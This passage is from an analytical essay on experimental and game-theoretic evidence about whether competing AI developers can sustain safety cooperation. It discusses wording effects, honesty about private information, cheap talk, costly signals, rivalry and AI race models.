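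Isaksen and colleagues tested positive and negative wording with 312 students in Oslo, using this game, the ordinary contribution game and a non-linear game. In the non-linear game, contributing became less rewarding as others gave more, but everybody shared the benefits equally. In the scores below, 0 is what selfish players would do and 100 is what is best for the group. A negative score means that players cooperated less than selfish players would.

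| Game | Groups | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contribution game | 27 | 46 | 26 |
| Non-linear contribution game | 12 | 21 | 18 |
| Common-pool game | 39 | −3 | −13 |

The ordinary game reproduced Andreoni's result, with a gap of about 20 points. The non-linear game showed no significant effect. In the common-pool game, the effect was barely significant at the usual 0.05 level in one test (*p* = 0.049) and not significant in the other, which allowed for the influence of group members on one another (*p* = 0.123).

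Isaksen and colleagues doubt that a warm glow explains the effect of wording, because a warm glow should produce the effect in all three games. They think it more likely that positive wording leads people to expect cooperation. In the ordinary game, conditional cooperators then give more. In the other two games, expecting others to cooperate also makes free-riding look more profitable, which can cancel the benefit.

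The explanation is plausible, but the non-linear result supports it only weakly. With only 12 groups, the margin of error around the 3-point gap is about 27 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the ordinary game. Isaksen and colleagues also cite a 1999 experiment by Willinger and Ziegelmeyer, which found that wording did have an effect in a different non-linear game where giving everything was still best for the group.

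The low scores in the common-pool game matter more for AI developers than the small difference between wordings. Even with the positive description, players harvested slightly more than selfish players would have. Andreoni describes a similar result from Charles Plott's 1983 market experiment, in which each trade imposed a loss on all the traders. The traders had a table for calculating the damage, but they essentially ignored it and were trading at the selfish level within two or three periods.

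A race to deploy therefore seems closer to the common-pool game than to the contribution game, at least while developers are competing for customers. The comparison is weaker if one firm's haste could cause a disaster that ruins them all. A developer may then have more reason to slow down when its rival does, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing firms.

Talk could still help in a common-pool setting. Isaksen and colleagues suggest that players might overcome the problem by discussing their strategy or taking turns, though their participants could do neither. In the 1992 common-pool experiment by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, face-to-face talk combined with penalties increased cooperation. The harm version of the business students' game is weaker evidence about a race, because its payoffs are the same as in the ordinary contribution game, so restraint by six players doesn't make cheating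 more profitable for the seventh.

### Harm to people outside the group

The victims in these experiments were fellow players, who could respond by cooperating less. An unsafe AI system may instead hurt people outside the developers' pact. *Give Everybody a Voice!* (Engel and Rockenbach, 2014) studied groups whose contributions affected passive outsiders. Without a vote, members contributed about the same amount whether their contributions helped the outsiders, harmed them or made no difference.

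Voting on a recommended contribution changed this. Groups contributed more when outsiders were unaffected and less when contributing would hurt the outsiders. A vote may therefore help the public, although it did not help the groups in Kroll and colleagues' experiment, most of which ignored the plans they had approved. But the harm in Engel and Rockenbach's experiment came from cooperating, as it would if developers agreed to raise prices. Members could spare the outsiders by keeping more of their own money, whereas a developer that spares the public by delaying a release gives up revenue.

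Describing harm as taking might work better when the victim is powerless. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) combined 39 experiments based on the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split money with a recipient who must accept the result. People were more generous when they could take money from the recipient than when they could give it, which is the opposite of Andreoni's result. Members of the public are more like that recipient than a rival developer is. However, a dictator decides alone, whereas many people take part in the decision to release an AI system, and each can feel only partly responsible.

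Harm from AI may also be harder to notice than a loss of 21 cents shown on everyone's screen at the end of a round. Egberts, Engel and Fairfield (2024) point out in *Out of Sight is Out of Mind?* that the private benefit of a harmful act often comes immediately and the public damage later. Skipping a safety test saves money this quarter, and in most cases nothing goes wrong. A fair test of whether talk reduces this kind of harm would let players discuss a small chance of a large loss several rounds away, with some of the loss falling on people outside the game.

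## Whether firms with private information will tell the truth

In nearly all the experiments so far, players knew what a contribution would cost and how much it would return. AI developers know much less about one another. One firm may know that a test is cheap to run, that its next model is almost ready, or that a danger is more serious than its rivals think. If it lies about any of this, the developers could agree on the wrong plan even if they all keep their promises.

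### What developers can hide

| What only the firm knows | Reason to overstate it | Reason to understate it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of its safety work | To get a smaller share of the joint work | To persuade rivals that they can afford the same work |
| Value of a joint project | To persuade rivals to contribute more | To get a smaller bill |
| Progress on its next model | To impress investors or discourage a rival | To hide a lead or avoid a promised pause |
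| Estimate of the risk | To make rivals slow down or spend more on safety | To justify its own release |

A developer might exaggerate or understate its need for a joint project, depending on what its report will affect. It might tell its rivals that the project is vital while they are deciding how much to give, then claim to have little use for it when the firms divide the cost.

A public statement reaches customers, investors and regulators as well as rivals. A developer that exaggerates a danger to slow its rivals may frighten its own customers, which gives it some reason to be accurate. It has less reason to be accurate in a private meeting.

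### Two firms and one test suite

Suppose two firms are considering a joint test suite that costs 10 units. Each firm values the suite at either 12 or 4, and only that firm knows which. Both report a value at the same time. If the reports add up to at least 10, the firms buy the suite and split the cost in proportion to their reports. Otherwise they pay nothing and get nothing.

If both firms are honest, they buy the suite unless both value it at 4. Not buying is the right decision in that case, because the suite would be worth only 8 to them together. But a firm that values the suite at 12 may do better by claiming to value it at 4.

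| Rival's report | Payoff for honestly reporting 12 | Payoff for falsely reporting 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 − 5 = 7 | 12 − 2.5 = 9.5 |
| 4 | 12 − 7.5 = 4.5 | 0 |

The lie gains 2.5 units if the rival reports 12 and loses 4.5 if the rival reports 4. If the rival is honest and has a probability *q* of valuing the suite at 12, lying pays when

9.5*q* > 7*q* + 4.5(1 − *q*)

which simplifies to *q* > 4.5/7, or about 0.64. A firm that values the suite at 4 has no reason to lie, because a claim of 12 would make it pay at least 5.

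Now suppose *q* is 0.8. Two firms that both value the suite at 12 may both claim 4, and then they don't buy it, even though it costs 10 and is worth 24 to them combined. They won't necessarily both lie, though, because a firm that expects its rival to claim 4 does better by being honest. In one stable outcome, the first firm always claims 4 and the second is always honest. They then buy the suite only when the second firm values it at 12, which happens 80% of the time, although it is worth buying 96% of the time. A developer known for caring little about safety would be well placed to be the firm that always claims 4.

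Splitting the cost differently would reduce the temptation to lie. If one firm reports 12 and the other 4, they could pay 6 and 4 instead of 7.5 and 2.5. Lying would then benefit a firm only if *q* exceeded 6/7, or about 0.86. The firms can't raise the low payment above 4, because a firm that really values the suite at 4 would refuse to take part.

### Why lying is safer in a larger group

Suppose five firms are considering a bigger suite that costs 25 units, still 5 per firm. The rules are the same, and each firm is equally likely to value the suite at 12 or 4. The reports now add up to at least 25 if any firm reports 12. A high-value firm that claims 4 therefore loses the suite only if the other four all report 4, which happens one time in 16 if they are honest. With two firms and the same odds, that would happen half the time.

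This reverses the incentive. In the two-firm version with even odds, a high-value firm earns 5.75 on average by being honest and 4.75 by lying. In the five-firm version, it earns about 4.9 by being honest and 8.6 by lying.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose from a yes. They prove that if these private values are independent of one another, the probability of agreeing to a worthwhile project falls toward zero as the group grows. They also give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows the project is worthwhile.

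The test suite example shows why. With 100 firms and a cost of 500, the suite is almost certainly worth buying, because its total value would be about 800. But one firm's report almost never determines whether the firms buy it, so each high-value firm claims to value it at 4 to reduce its bill. The reports then total 400, and the firms don't buy the suite. Charging everyone 5 wouldn't solve the problem, because the firms that value the suite at 4 would refuse to pay.

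The theorem is less discouraging for AI developers than it may seem. There are few leading developers, so each firm's report could still affect the outcome. Their private values are also unlikely to be independent, because they study similar models and read the same research. In theory, an organiser could therefore use one firm's report to judge whether another's was plausible.

They could also withhold the suite from firms that don't pay. In the group of 100, an access fee of 11 would raise about 550 from the 50 or so firms that value the suite at 12, which is enough to cover the cost. But the other firms would go without it, and their systems might be the ones that most need testing.

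### How much an honest message can convey

The firms in the example made reports that determined their bills. Developers are more likely to begin with cheap talk, where a false message carries no direct penalty. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model is the standard analysis of what such talk can convey. In the model, an informed person reveals more when their preferences are closer to the listener's, as summarised in Cox and Stoddard's *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas* (2018).

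Suppose one developer learns how dangerous a new technique is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. Its rivals want to spend an amount equal to the danger, but the developer wants them to spend 10 more than that. If the rivals believed the exact numbers it reported, it would report 60 whenever the danger was 50. They would learn to discount its numbers, and it would then exaggerate further.

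The developer can still credibly tell its rivals whether the danger is above or below 30. Rivals who hear "below" spend 15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "above" spend 65. When the danger is 30, the developer wants them to spend 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. At any lower level it prefers that they spend 15, and at any higher level it prefers 65. It therefore has no reason to lie, but its rivals learn only which of two broad ranges the danger falls in.

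The developer could credibly distinguish up to seven ranges if it wanted its rivals to spend only 1 more than they would choose, but it could convey nothing if it wanted them to spend 25 more. This is one reason to be suspicious of very precise risk estimates from a firm that would benefit if its rivals slowed down.

Firms have the least reason to tell the truth in the contribution game, because each wants its rivals to contribute everything whether shared safety work is worth a lot or a little, as long as it is worth something. Cox and Stoddard prove that messages between selfish players can't produce any contributions in this game. If players believed good news about the value of contributing, a player with bad news would report good news too, so nobody would have a reason to believe it.

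Chang (2020), in *Should the Talk be Cheap in Contribution Games?*, likewise finds that talk among selfish players conveys nothing when the good is public. But if the group can exclude people from the good, enough rounds of talk can lead to the efficient outcome.

### Talk before a joint project

Talk can help more when a project needs a minimum total contribution, because even a selfish firm wants to avoid paying for a project that will fail. *On the Limits of Cheap Talk for Public Good Provision* (Costa and Moreira, 2012) studies two players who can fund a project that costs 100. Each player privately values the project at between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and both lose their contributions if the total falls short. Without talk, selfish players contribute nothing.

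The two players can do better if they can first say yes or no to the project. Each says yes if the project is worth more than 50 to them, and each pays 50 if both say yes. They then fund the project a quarter of the time, although it is worth funding half the time. For example, they don't fund it when it is worth 80 to one player and 40 to the other, even though its total value of 120 exceeds its cost of 100.

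Costa and Moreira prove that more detailed messages don't make the project any more likely if players have to be willing to answer honestly. For example, if saying "75 to 100" led a player to pay more than 50, a player who valued the project at 80 would say "50 to 75" instead. A long questionnaire about what each developer would gain from a joint laboratory might therefore reveal little more than which firms were willing to pay an equal share.

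Costa and Moreira tested this with 96 students in Brazil, who played 25 rounds with new partners each round. Some could not communicate, some could say yes or no, and some could choose among four ranges for their intended contribution.

| Messages allowed | Projects funded | Wasted contributions per pair | Earnings per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 32.7 | 171.9 |
| Yes or no | 14.0% | 22.0 | 182.3 |
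| Four ranges | 19.8% | 22.8 | 183.5 |

Talk raised earnings because players stopped paying into projects that were going to fail, but it didn't lead to more projects. Messages that chose among four ranges did about as well as yes-or-no messages. The evidence is limited because each row comes from only two sessions. A refund would also prevent most of the waste without talk. Costa and Moreira cite a 2005 experiment by Menezes and Saraiva in which a refund rule increased contributions and yes-or-no messages did not.

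Firms can also hide their costs. Suppose a testing programme needs two of three developers to take part and is worth 10 to each of the three. Ideally, the two with the lowest costs would do the work. But a firm whose cost is 3 would gain 7 by taking part and 10 if the other two did the work instead, so it may claim that its cost is too high.

Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy (2017), in *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games*, tested a game of this kind in groups of three, where two members had to contribute and each member knew only their own cost of contributing. Before deciding, members of some groups sent each other one of two messages, others sent a number from a larger set, and others typed freely. The researchers also calculated the best result theoretically possible with each form of communication.

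Only free typing significantly improved efficiency, and it reached the theoretical limit. Exchanging numbers did not help significantly, as was also the case in Bochet, Page and Putterman's experiment, where players had no private costs to hide. The theoretical limit is below what fully informed players could achieve, because players need a reason to be honest about their costs. A good conversation can therefore help developers divide the work, but it probably won't make every firm reveal its costs.

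An earlier experiment with simple messages had similar results. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1991), in *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game*, gave players private endowments instead of private costs, again with a threshold of two out of three. Players relied heavily on the yes-or-no messages they received but were less systematic in sending them. According to Costa and Moreira, the messages did not make the groups more efficient.

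### Messages about what safety work is worth

Developers may disagree about whether shared safety work is worth doing. Each has some evidence from its own research, and they would make better decisions if they pooled it. But each is tempted to exaggerate the work's value, because its rivals will contribute more money if they are persuaded.

Cox and Stoddard put students in groups of three for ten rounds. In each round, a student could keep a token worth 70 cents or contribute it. A contributed token returned either 1.1 tokens to every member or nothing, with equal probability. Each student saw a private signal, "High" or "Low", that was right 80% of the time and was never shown to the others. In some groups, members could then send one another the message "High" or "Low".

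A selfish student who saw a High signal and heard nothing from the others would keep the token, because the expected return from contributing it was only 0.88. Contributing had a higher expected return than keeping the token only if all three signals were High, and students could know that only by trusting one another.

The students were surprisingly honest. They told the truth 98% of the time after a High signal and 89% of the time after a Low signal, which gave them a reason to lie. Of the 96 students who could send messages, 75 told the truth in all ten rounds. Honesty did not decline toward the end, so students weren't just protecting a reputation they could use later.

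The students also trusted one another. About 84% of decisions followed the majority of three signals, the student's own and those reported in the two messages. Cox and Stoddard found that students with a Low signal contributed about 55 percentage points more often if they received two High messages than if they received none. Talk improved decisions mainly when a student's own signal was wrong.

Lying would not have gained them much, however. A lie after a Low signal helped only if the return was actually high (a 20% chance) and the other two signals were split (32%). In that case it brought in two extra tokens, each worth 1.1 to the liar. The expected gain was 0.2 × 0.32 × 2.2, or about 0.14 tokens. Cox and Stoddard therefore ran two more versions in which the gain from lying was larger.

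| Version | Possible returns | Signal accuracy | Gain from lying | Honest after a Low signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 or 1.1 | 80% | 14% of a token | 89% |
| Narrower range of returns | 0.3 or 0.8 | 80% | 26% of a token | about 72% |
| Less accurate signal | 0 or 1.1 | 70% | 28% of a token | about 78% |

The gain from a lie rose from about 10 cents to 18 or 19 cents, and honesty fell by 11 to 17 percentage points. Messages still improved decisions in the two new versions, but by less.

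AI developers' situation is probably closer to the new versions than to the original. In the narrower range, a liar got some benefit from contributions even when the return was low. Similarly, a developer would usually get some benefit from its rivals' safety work even if it had exaggerated the danger. Developers' private evidence about a possible catastrophe may also be less reliable than a signal that is right 70% of the time, and they have far more than 19 cents to gain.

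Lying also damaged later cooperation. The students couldn't prove that someone had lied, but they could notice when a member sent "High" and then kept the token, even though the other two messages weren't both "Low". After students saw this in the original version, their odds of contributing when the information was mixed were about three quarters lower.

A few students sent "Low" after seeing a High signal, and they contributed less often than students who had reported the same signal truthfully. Cox and Stoddard suggest that these students had already decided to keep the token and wanted to look justified, but such cases were rare, and they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. A developer that planned to skip a joint programme might similarly play down the risk.

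Cox and Stoddard had 24 students choose their messages in advance for each signal they might see, and these students were much less honest than those who saw a signal and then replied. A developer's staff often decide in advance what to say if a test goes badly, and they may find it easier to mislead this way than when somebody asks them a direct question in a meeting. The experiment had only eight groups, though, so it is limited evidence.

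Cox, de Geest and colleagues (2026), in *Group Size, Communication, and Common-Value Public Goods*, repeated the experiment with 189 students in groups of 3, 7 and 21. The signal was right 70% of the time, and the return was 1.2 or 0.04. They expected the temptation to lie to be strongest in groups of seven, because a lie can sway more people in a larger group, but one message is rarely decisive in a very large group.

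The last two columns show how often students contributed when the return was high but their own signal was wrongly Low.

| Group size | Gain from lying, as a share of the endowment | Honest after a Low signal | Contributed, no talk | Contributed, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 79% | 18% | 51% |
| 7 | 43% | 75% | 19% | 66% |
| 21 | 24% | 75% | 23% | 68% |

Players were slightly less honest in the larger groups, including the groups of 21, where they had the least to gain from lying. Talk still helped the larger groups more, because they had more signals to combine and most players reported theirs honestly. This is encouraging for discussions about whether a danger is real. The result is consistent with Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem, which concerns people who value a project differently and must agree on how to pay for it. In this experiment, all players got the same return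 and differed only in their evidence.

These experiments probably overstate how honest developers would be. Cox and Stoddard cite a 2013 study by Gneezy and co-authors in which some people always told the truth, some always lied, and some lied only when it paid enough. A company can choose which kind of person speaks for it. It can also mislead without saying anything false. In a 2011 experiment by Serra-Garcia and co-authors, which Cox and Stoddard also describe, informed leaders often exaggerated when the return was intermediate. When they could send a vague message, such as that the return was intermediate or high, they often did that instead.

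### Signals of good intent

Developers also have private information about their own intentions. A firm may plan to put safety first, or it may only want its rivals and the public to think so. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses the term "beneficence signalling" for the ways AI developers indicate that their technology and methods are good for society. These include ethics principles, press releases about reducing harm, scores on fairness tests and agreements to undergo independent audits.

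Rosenstock argues that a stated commitment signals good intent only if firms that make it reliably behave better than firms that don't. Any developer can publish a list of principles, so publishing one reveals little about whether the developer will follow it. The argument is conceptual, and Rosenstock doesn't measure how well such statements predict behaviour.

Expense alone does not make a signal reliable either. In the earlier example of five developers with 10 units each, suppose four will contribute everything if they believe the fifth will, and nothing otherwise. Convincing them raises the fifth developer's payoff from 10 to 20 if it is sincere, and from 10 to 26 if it plans to cheat. The cheat gains more from looking sincere, so it would be willing to pay more for an expensive safety conference or advertising campaign.

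A signal separates sincere firms from cheats only if it costs a cheat more than 16 units and a sincere firm less than 10. Letting outside researchers inspect test records might meet this condition. A firm that has already done the tests gives up little, but one that has skipped them must either do them or reveal that it hasn't.

A developer can also support a warning by spending its own money first. Cox and Stoddard describe experiments on leading by example, in which one informed player gives first and the others tend to follow. Suppose that only one of the five developers knows whether a unit of shared safety work returns 0.4 to each firm or nothing, and that the others will match what it gives. If it gives all 10 of its units, it ends with 20 if the work is valuable and 0 if it is worthless, compared with 10 if it gives nothing. Its contribution is therefore good evidence that the work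 is valuable.

The evidence is weaker if the work is worth something either way. With a low return of 0.25 instead of zero, the developer would end with 12.5 by giving everything, so it could profit by contributing and letting its rivals think the return was 0.4. (They would also end with 12.5 instead of 10, so this particular deception would leave them better off.)

Competition limits what firms can spend on signals. Rosenstock notes that cheap signals needn't involve any real change in behaviour, while expensive ones may be incompatible with commercial success. A developer with a comfortable lead could delay a release to show that it takes a danger seriously, but one struggling to keep up might not be able to, even if equally sincere. Rivals could then wrongly conclude that the struggling developer was acting in bad faith. Rosenstock suggests that leading companies could use their position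 to establish signals that others feel they have to copy.

Signals can also become less informative once firms know that others rely on them. If rivals judge a developer by its score on a published safety test, the developer can train its model to pass that test without making the model safer in other respects. This would be harder to do with a test the developer hasn't seen.

Verification can replace talk when the private information leaves a record that an outsider can check. In the two-firm example with *q* at 0.8, a high-value firm gains only 1.1 units on average by claiming 4. If an auditor caught half of these lies, a fine of a little over 2.2 units would make lying unprofitable. By comparison, a firm that promised to contribute 10 units needed a deposit of more than 12 at the same detection rate. A false report is easier to deter because the liar already risks losing the suite.

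But the auditor would need to verify that the suite was worth 12 to the firm, and the firm's own executives may disagree about that. An auditor can more easily check past costs or the number of incidents. Nobody can verify what a firm intends to do next year, so a forfeitable deposit is more useful for claims about future plans.

Risk estimates can be partly verified. A developer can't prove that a technique has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, but it can share the test that raised its concern so that rivals can run it on their own models.

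## Whether rivals with unequal stakes can cooperate as equal volunteers do

A developer that shares a safety test may improve its rivals' products and lose customers to them. In most of the experiments, players started with equal money, got equal returns, and were no worse off afterwards if others earned more. AI developers, by contrast, compete for many of the same customers and researchers, and some have far more money and computing power than others.

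### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Suppose each of the five developers values its own profit minus half the average profit of its four rivals. Giving one unit still costs a developer 0.6 directly. It also raises each rival's profit by 0.4, which the developer counts as a loss of 0.2, so the total cost of giving rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

| What happens | Firm's own profit | Rivals' average profit | Value to the firm |
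|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Nobody gives | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Only this firm keeps its money | 26 | 16 | 18 |
| Only this firm gives | 4 | 14 | −3 |

Every firm still prefers full cooperation to none, but by 5 units instead of 10, and a firm that cheats now gains 8 instead of 6. If the pact has no end date and one act of cheating ends it for good, a firm does best by contributing if the weight *w* that it puts on the next round satisfies

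*w* ≥ (18 − 10) / (18 − 5) = 8/13

or about 0.62, compared with 0.375 for firms that care only about their own profit. If the others take two years to notice cheating, the required weight rises to about 0.78.

The fraction of one half is an assumption. If firms instead subtracted all of their rivals' average profit, they would care only about their lead, which a benefit shared equally does not change. Everyone giving and nobody giving would then both be worth zero to them, and no amount of patience would make them cooperate.

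Askell and colleagues name five factors that help competing companies cooperate. Each corresponds to something in this game.

| Factor | What it means for the five developers | Profit only | With rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low advantage | Gain from keeping the money while the others give | 6 | 8 |
| Low exposure | Loss from giving while the others keep theirs | 6 | 8 |
| Shared upside and shared downside | Gap between everyone giving and nobody giving | 10 | 5 |
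| High trust | Confidence a firm needs that the others will cooperate, if *w* is 0.7 | 26% | 69% |

(The last row assumes that the four rivals either all contribute until somebody cheats or all keep their money from the start.)

Trust helps only because the game repeats. When *w* is 0.7, a firm that is 50% sure its rivals will cooperate would also cooperate if it cared only about profit, but would refuse if it also disliked seeing them succeed.

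Askell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when the leading developers are close together, because a firm that skimps on safety then has a better chance of overtaking. The problem can also worsen when one developer mistakenly underestimates the danger, because it sees less harm in cutting corners and its more careful rivals then expect it to cheat.

Developers can change some of these numbers themselves. For example, paying in monthly instalments lowers a firm's exposure. Firms can also agree on a level of safety spending while competing as hard as ever on everything else, which Askell and colleagues describe as a mixture of cooperation and competition.

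### A race that somebody can win

Each round of the contribution game starts afresh, but a lead in AI carries over from one year to the next. If one developer can get so far ahead that the others never catch up, the game ends for it once it does. It no longer needs their contributions, so their threat to stop paying doesn't deter it. A firm that expects to win next year is therefore already in its last round, and the unravelling argument applies. Its rivals have the same reason to stop contributing if they expect the game to end.

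The firms probably won't know in advance when the race will end, which helps sustain cooperation. If a developer values a unit next year at 0.9 units today, cooperation can last if the chance of the race ending within a year is at most about 58%, or about 32% with rivalry. But that chance presumably rises as a developer nears the finish, so the pact would be weakest when the systems were most powerful.

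Cheating may also end the race sooner. Suppose spending 10 units on speed for a year raises a firm's chance of winning by five percentage points, and winning is worth 200 units. That head start is worth 10 units, so cheating brings in 36 units in the first year instead of 26. The required weight is then (36 − 20) / (36 − 10), which happens to be 8/13 again, even for a firm that doesn't care how well its rivals do. The head start is probably why the threat of retaliation made no difference in Han and colleagues' race model.

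Askell and colleagues consider the possibility that AI development is a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of one another and no single system decides the outcome. The unravelling argument is weaker in such a race. But they cite research suggesting that perpetual races tend to end with one dominant firm, and note that very rapid progress could make the contest more like a single round.

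One remedy is to make winning less valuable. Under a windfall clause, firms promise in advance to give up part of any extraordinary profit from AI. If the winner in the example had to give up half of its 200 units, the head start would be worth 5, and the required weight would fall from 0.62 to about 0.52. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) shows that, in one model of an AI race, such a clause can in theory guarantee full safety and leave every firm better off, provided the firms sign before a clear leader emerges. Once a firm knows it is ahead, it has much more to lose by signing. The firms must also trust the eventual winner to pay, who by then may be richer and more powerful than anyone trying to collect.

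### What a promise means to competitors

Competition can also change how people read a promise. In *Communication in context*, Casella, Kartik and colleagues gave one player, the sender, the chance to divide $10 with another, the receiver. The sender first promised an amount, and the receiver then decided whether to play. If the receiver refused, each got $2. In other sessions, two senders made promises to the same receiver, who could choose between them. The chosen sender could then hand over any amount, regardless of the promise.

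In the laboratory sessions, senders without a rival promised an average of $4.90, and senders who had to compete promised an average of $5.90. Competition did not significantly change how much senders handed over, how much receivers expected or how often receivers agreed to play.

Among senders without a rival, more than half of those who promised $6 chose to hand over nothing. When two senders competed, fewer than a fifth of those who promised $6 did so, and receivers treated the promise about as they treated a promise of $5 from a sender without a rival. Casella and colleagues call this "6 is the new 5". Competing senders who promised $7 handed over less on average, and receivers did not believe them.

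There is less evidence for this change in meaning than for the rise in promises, because senders without a rival promised $6 only 32 times in the laboratory. In an online version, competition raised promises by only 40 cents on the same scale, and people took the promises more literally.

Casella and colleagues explain the result with a model in which some senders always keep their word and others never do. An honest sender without a rival has no reason to promise more than the usual $5, because the receiver will accept that. An honest sender with a rival might lose to a higher offer, so some honest senders promise $6 and mean it. This makes a $6 promise believable, so dishonest senders can make it too without being identified.

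AI developers often make promises to people who can choose between them, such as customers and job applicants. If every developer inflates its safety promises a little, experienced customers may learn to discount them, and nobody is deceived. Inflation would do more damage in a pact, because an auditor has to compare what a firm spent with the amount it pledged, and a firm that fell short could claim that everyone had understood that amount loosely.

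### Rivals who fix prices

Price-fixing is useful evidence because the firms involved compete and can't ask a court to enforce the deal. Lysine and vitamin cartels coordinated through ordinary conversation. Experimenters have reproduced this in games where players earn more if they all keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the others.

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, used a game in which even selfish players could cooperate if they shared an understanding that cheating would be punished. Credible threats to punish cheating were the most effective messages, and promises to cooperate also helped. But when players had to choose from a limited set of messages, they did not make credible threats, even though the set allowed them.

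The form of communication also affected how long cooperation lasted. According to an earlier version of Kühn and Cooper's paper, collusion rose at first but quickly collapsed when messages were limited. With a free chat window, it declined at first and then recovered.

In the contribution experiments, the successful messages mostly proposed a figure and urged everyone to match it. These findings suggest that developers meeting to discuss safety spending might do better if each also said what it would do if it found that a member had stopped paying. They would probably be more comfortable exchanging promises than threats.

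Cooper and Kühn also found that players colluded more when they could renegotiate. Some theories predict the opposite, because the prospect of forgiveness weakens the threat of punishment. The finding makes four developers' temptation to forgive a fifth less worrying, at least if they could first tell it what they thought of its conduct.

Charging for messages may also help. Fonseca and Normann (2012) summarise an experiment by Andersson and Wengström in which markets with two sellers had higher prices and more stable collusion when sending a message cost money. Even when messages were free, prices stayed above the level that theory predicts for selfish competitors.

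So competition alone doesn't stop talk from working. But a cartel has two advantages over a safety pact. Its members can often see one another's prices, while safety budgets are mostly hidden. Also, a member that undercuts the agreed price gains extra sales only until the others respond, whereas an AI developer that cheats may keep its technical lead.

### Firms with different resources and returns

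Suppose one of the five developers gets back only 0.25 from each unit in the fund, perhaps because it sells few of the systems that the shared tests cover. The others still get 0.4. This firm ends with 12.5 if all five give everything, and with 20 if it alone keeps its money. Leaving rivalry aside, it must give the next round a weight of at least 0.75 for continued giving to be worthwhile, twice the weight needed before.

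The other four firms could let the firm with a return of 0.25 pay 5 units instead of 10, which would bring its required weight back to 0.375. The fund would then be smaller, so the weight the other four need would rise from 0.375 to about 0.43. That is a good trade if the firm's return really is that low, but any firm could claim a low return to get the discount.

Experiments suggest that inequality causes the most trouble when a group has to agree on shares. Margreiter, Sutter and Dittrich (2005), in *Individual and Collective Choice and Voting in Common Pool Resource Problem*, compared equal and unequal groups that shared a limited resource. Unequal groups used it as efficiently as equal ones when each player decided alone, but did worse when groups could propose and vote on how to divide it.

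Members of unequal groups may also vote for rules that apply only to other members. Noussair and Tan tested this in 2011 with players who got either high or low returns from the group account. The most effective rule allowed punishment of anyone who contributed less than average. Groups seldom adopted it, because players preferred rules that punished only the other type. Large developers could likewise favour penalties for firms that skip expensive tests, and small developers could favour penalties in proportion to revenue.

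Voting can still help an unequal group. *Collective choice fosters sustainable resource management in the presence of asymmetric opportunities* (Nockur, Arndt and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 248 people shared a resource in groups of four whose members had unequal opportunities to consume it. Groups managed the resource more sustainably when they chose collectively than when each member chose alone. This is compatible with Margreiter and colleagues' result if voting helps unequal groups, but less than it helps equal ones.

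Inequality is also a problem when a project needs a minimum total contribution. In *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues gave players different amounts of money and asked each group to reach a fixed target through a series of contributions. A group that failed had a 50% chance of losing all its remaining money. Unequal groups were less likely to reach the target, though communication made success much more likely. Five developers of unequal size could agree that a joint laboratory was worth building and still fail to build it because they disagreed about whether to split the bill equally or by revenue.

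### Companies as players

Several people usually decide a company's contribution, and groups don't always behave as their members would alone. In one set of experiments, players could transfer money to a partner, who could respond with costly effort. Teams whose members had to agree unanimously, without meeting one another, transferred less and made less effort than individuals did. Teams whose members talked face to face transferred more and made more effort than individuals. Gillet and co-authors found in 2009 that a team's behaviour in a shared-resource game also depended on whether it decided by majority or unanimity.

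A developer's executives might therefore be more generous if they discussed a safety contribution in a meeting than if each approved it separately in a document. A company could easily make this change, though the evidence comes from small teams dividing modest sums.

Private conversations among some members are another danger. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2018) studied teams in which partners could talk without another member hearing them. The partners sometimes tricked the excluded member into contributing and then took all the profit. Two AI developers with a common investor or cloud supplier could make a similar side deal, and the other three might contribute less even if they only suspected one.

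### Models of AI competition

Several economic models from 2026 are about how competition affects safety when firms choose their own spending. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at a broad range of mental tasks. Speed makes a firm more likely to finish first, while safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises.

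When there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though building the technology has a negative expected value for them. Suppose there is an even chance of a disaster in which every firm loses 100 units, and that otherwise the winner gets 60. The winner's expected payoff is 30 − 50 = −20, and every other firm's is −50. All the firms would be better off if nobody built the technology, but a firm that expects a rival to build it would rather win the race.

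In this model, giving each firm more money always speeds up the race. It can also make the outcome safer when there are few firms, because each can afford more safety work as well as more speed, but it makes a catastrophe more likely when there are many.

One firm can achieve more in this model than in the contribution game. In the contribution game, a rival gains 6 units by keeping its money whether or not the first firm commits. In the race, a firm that convincingly commits to more safety and less speed leads its competitors to slow down too, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work. The commitment has to be credible, so an announcement alone would probably not be enough.

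In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) examine the decision to release a system. Each of two firms can release now or spend a period on private tests, which give imperfect information. An early release wins a larger share of the market and reveals whether the system is safe. The firm can then withdraw an unsafe system, but only after it has done some harm.

Competition can lead these firms to release too early or too late. When the chance of an unsafe system is fairly low, they may release too early for fear of losing the market. When it is higher, each may wait for the other to experiment on the public, even though both would earn more if both released. When it is higher still, neither releases, which is also what they would choose if they decided jointly. A pact that rewarded every delay could therefore reward free-riding.

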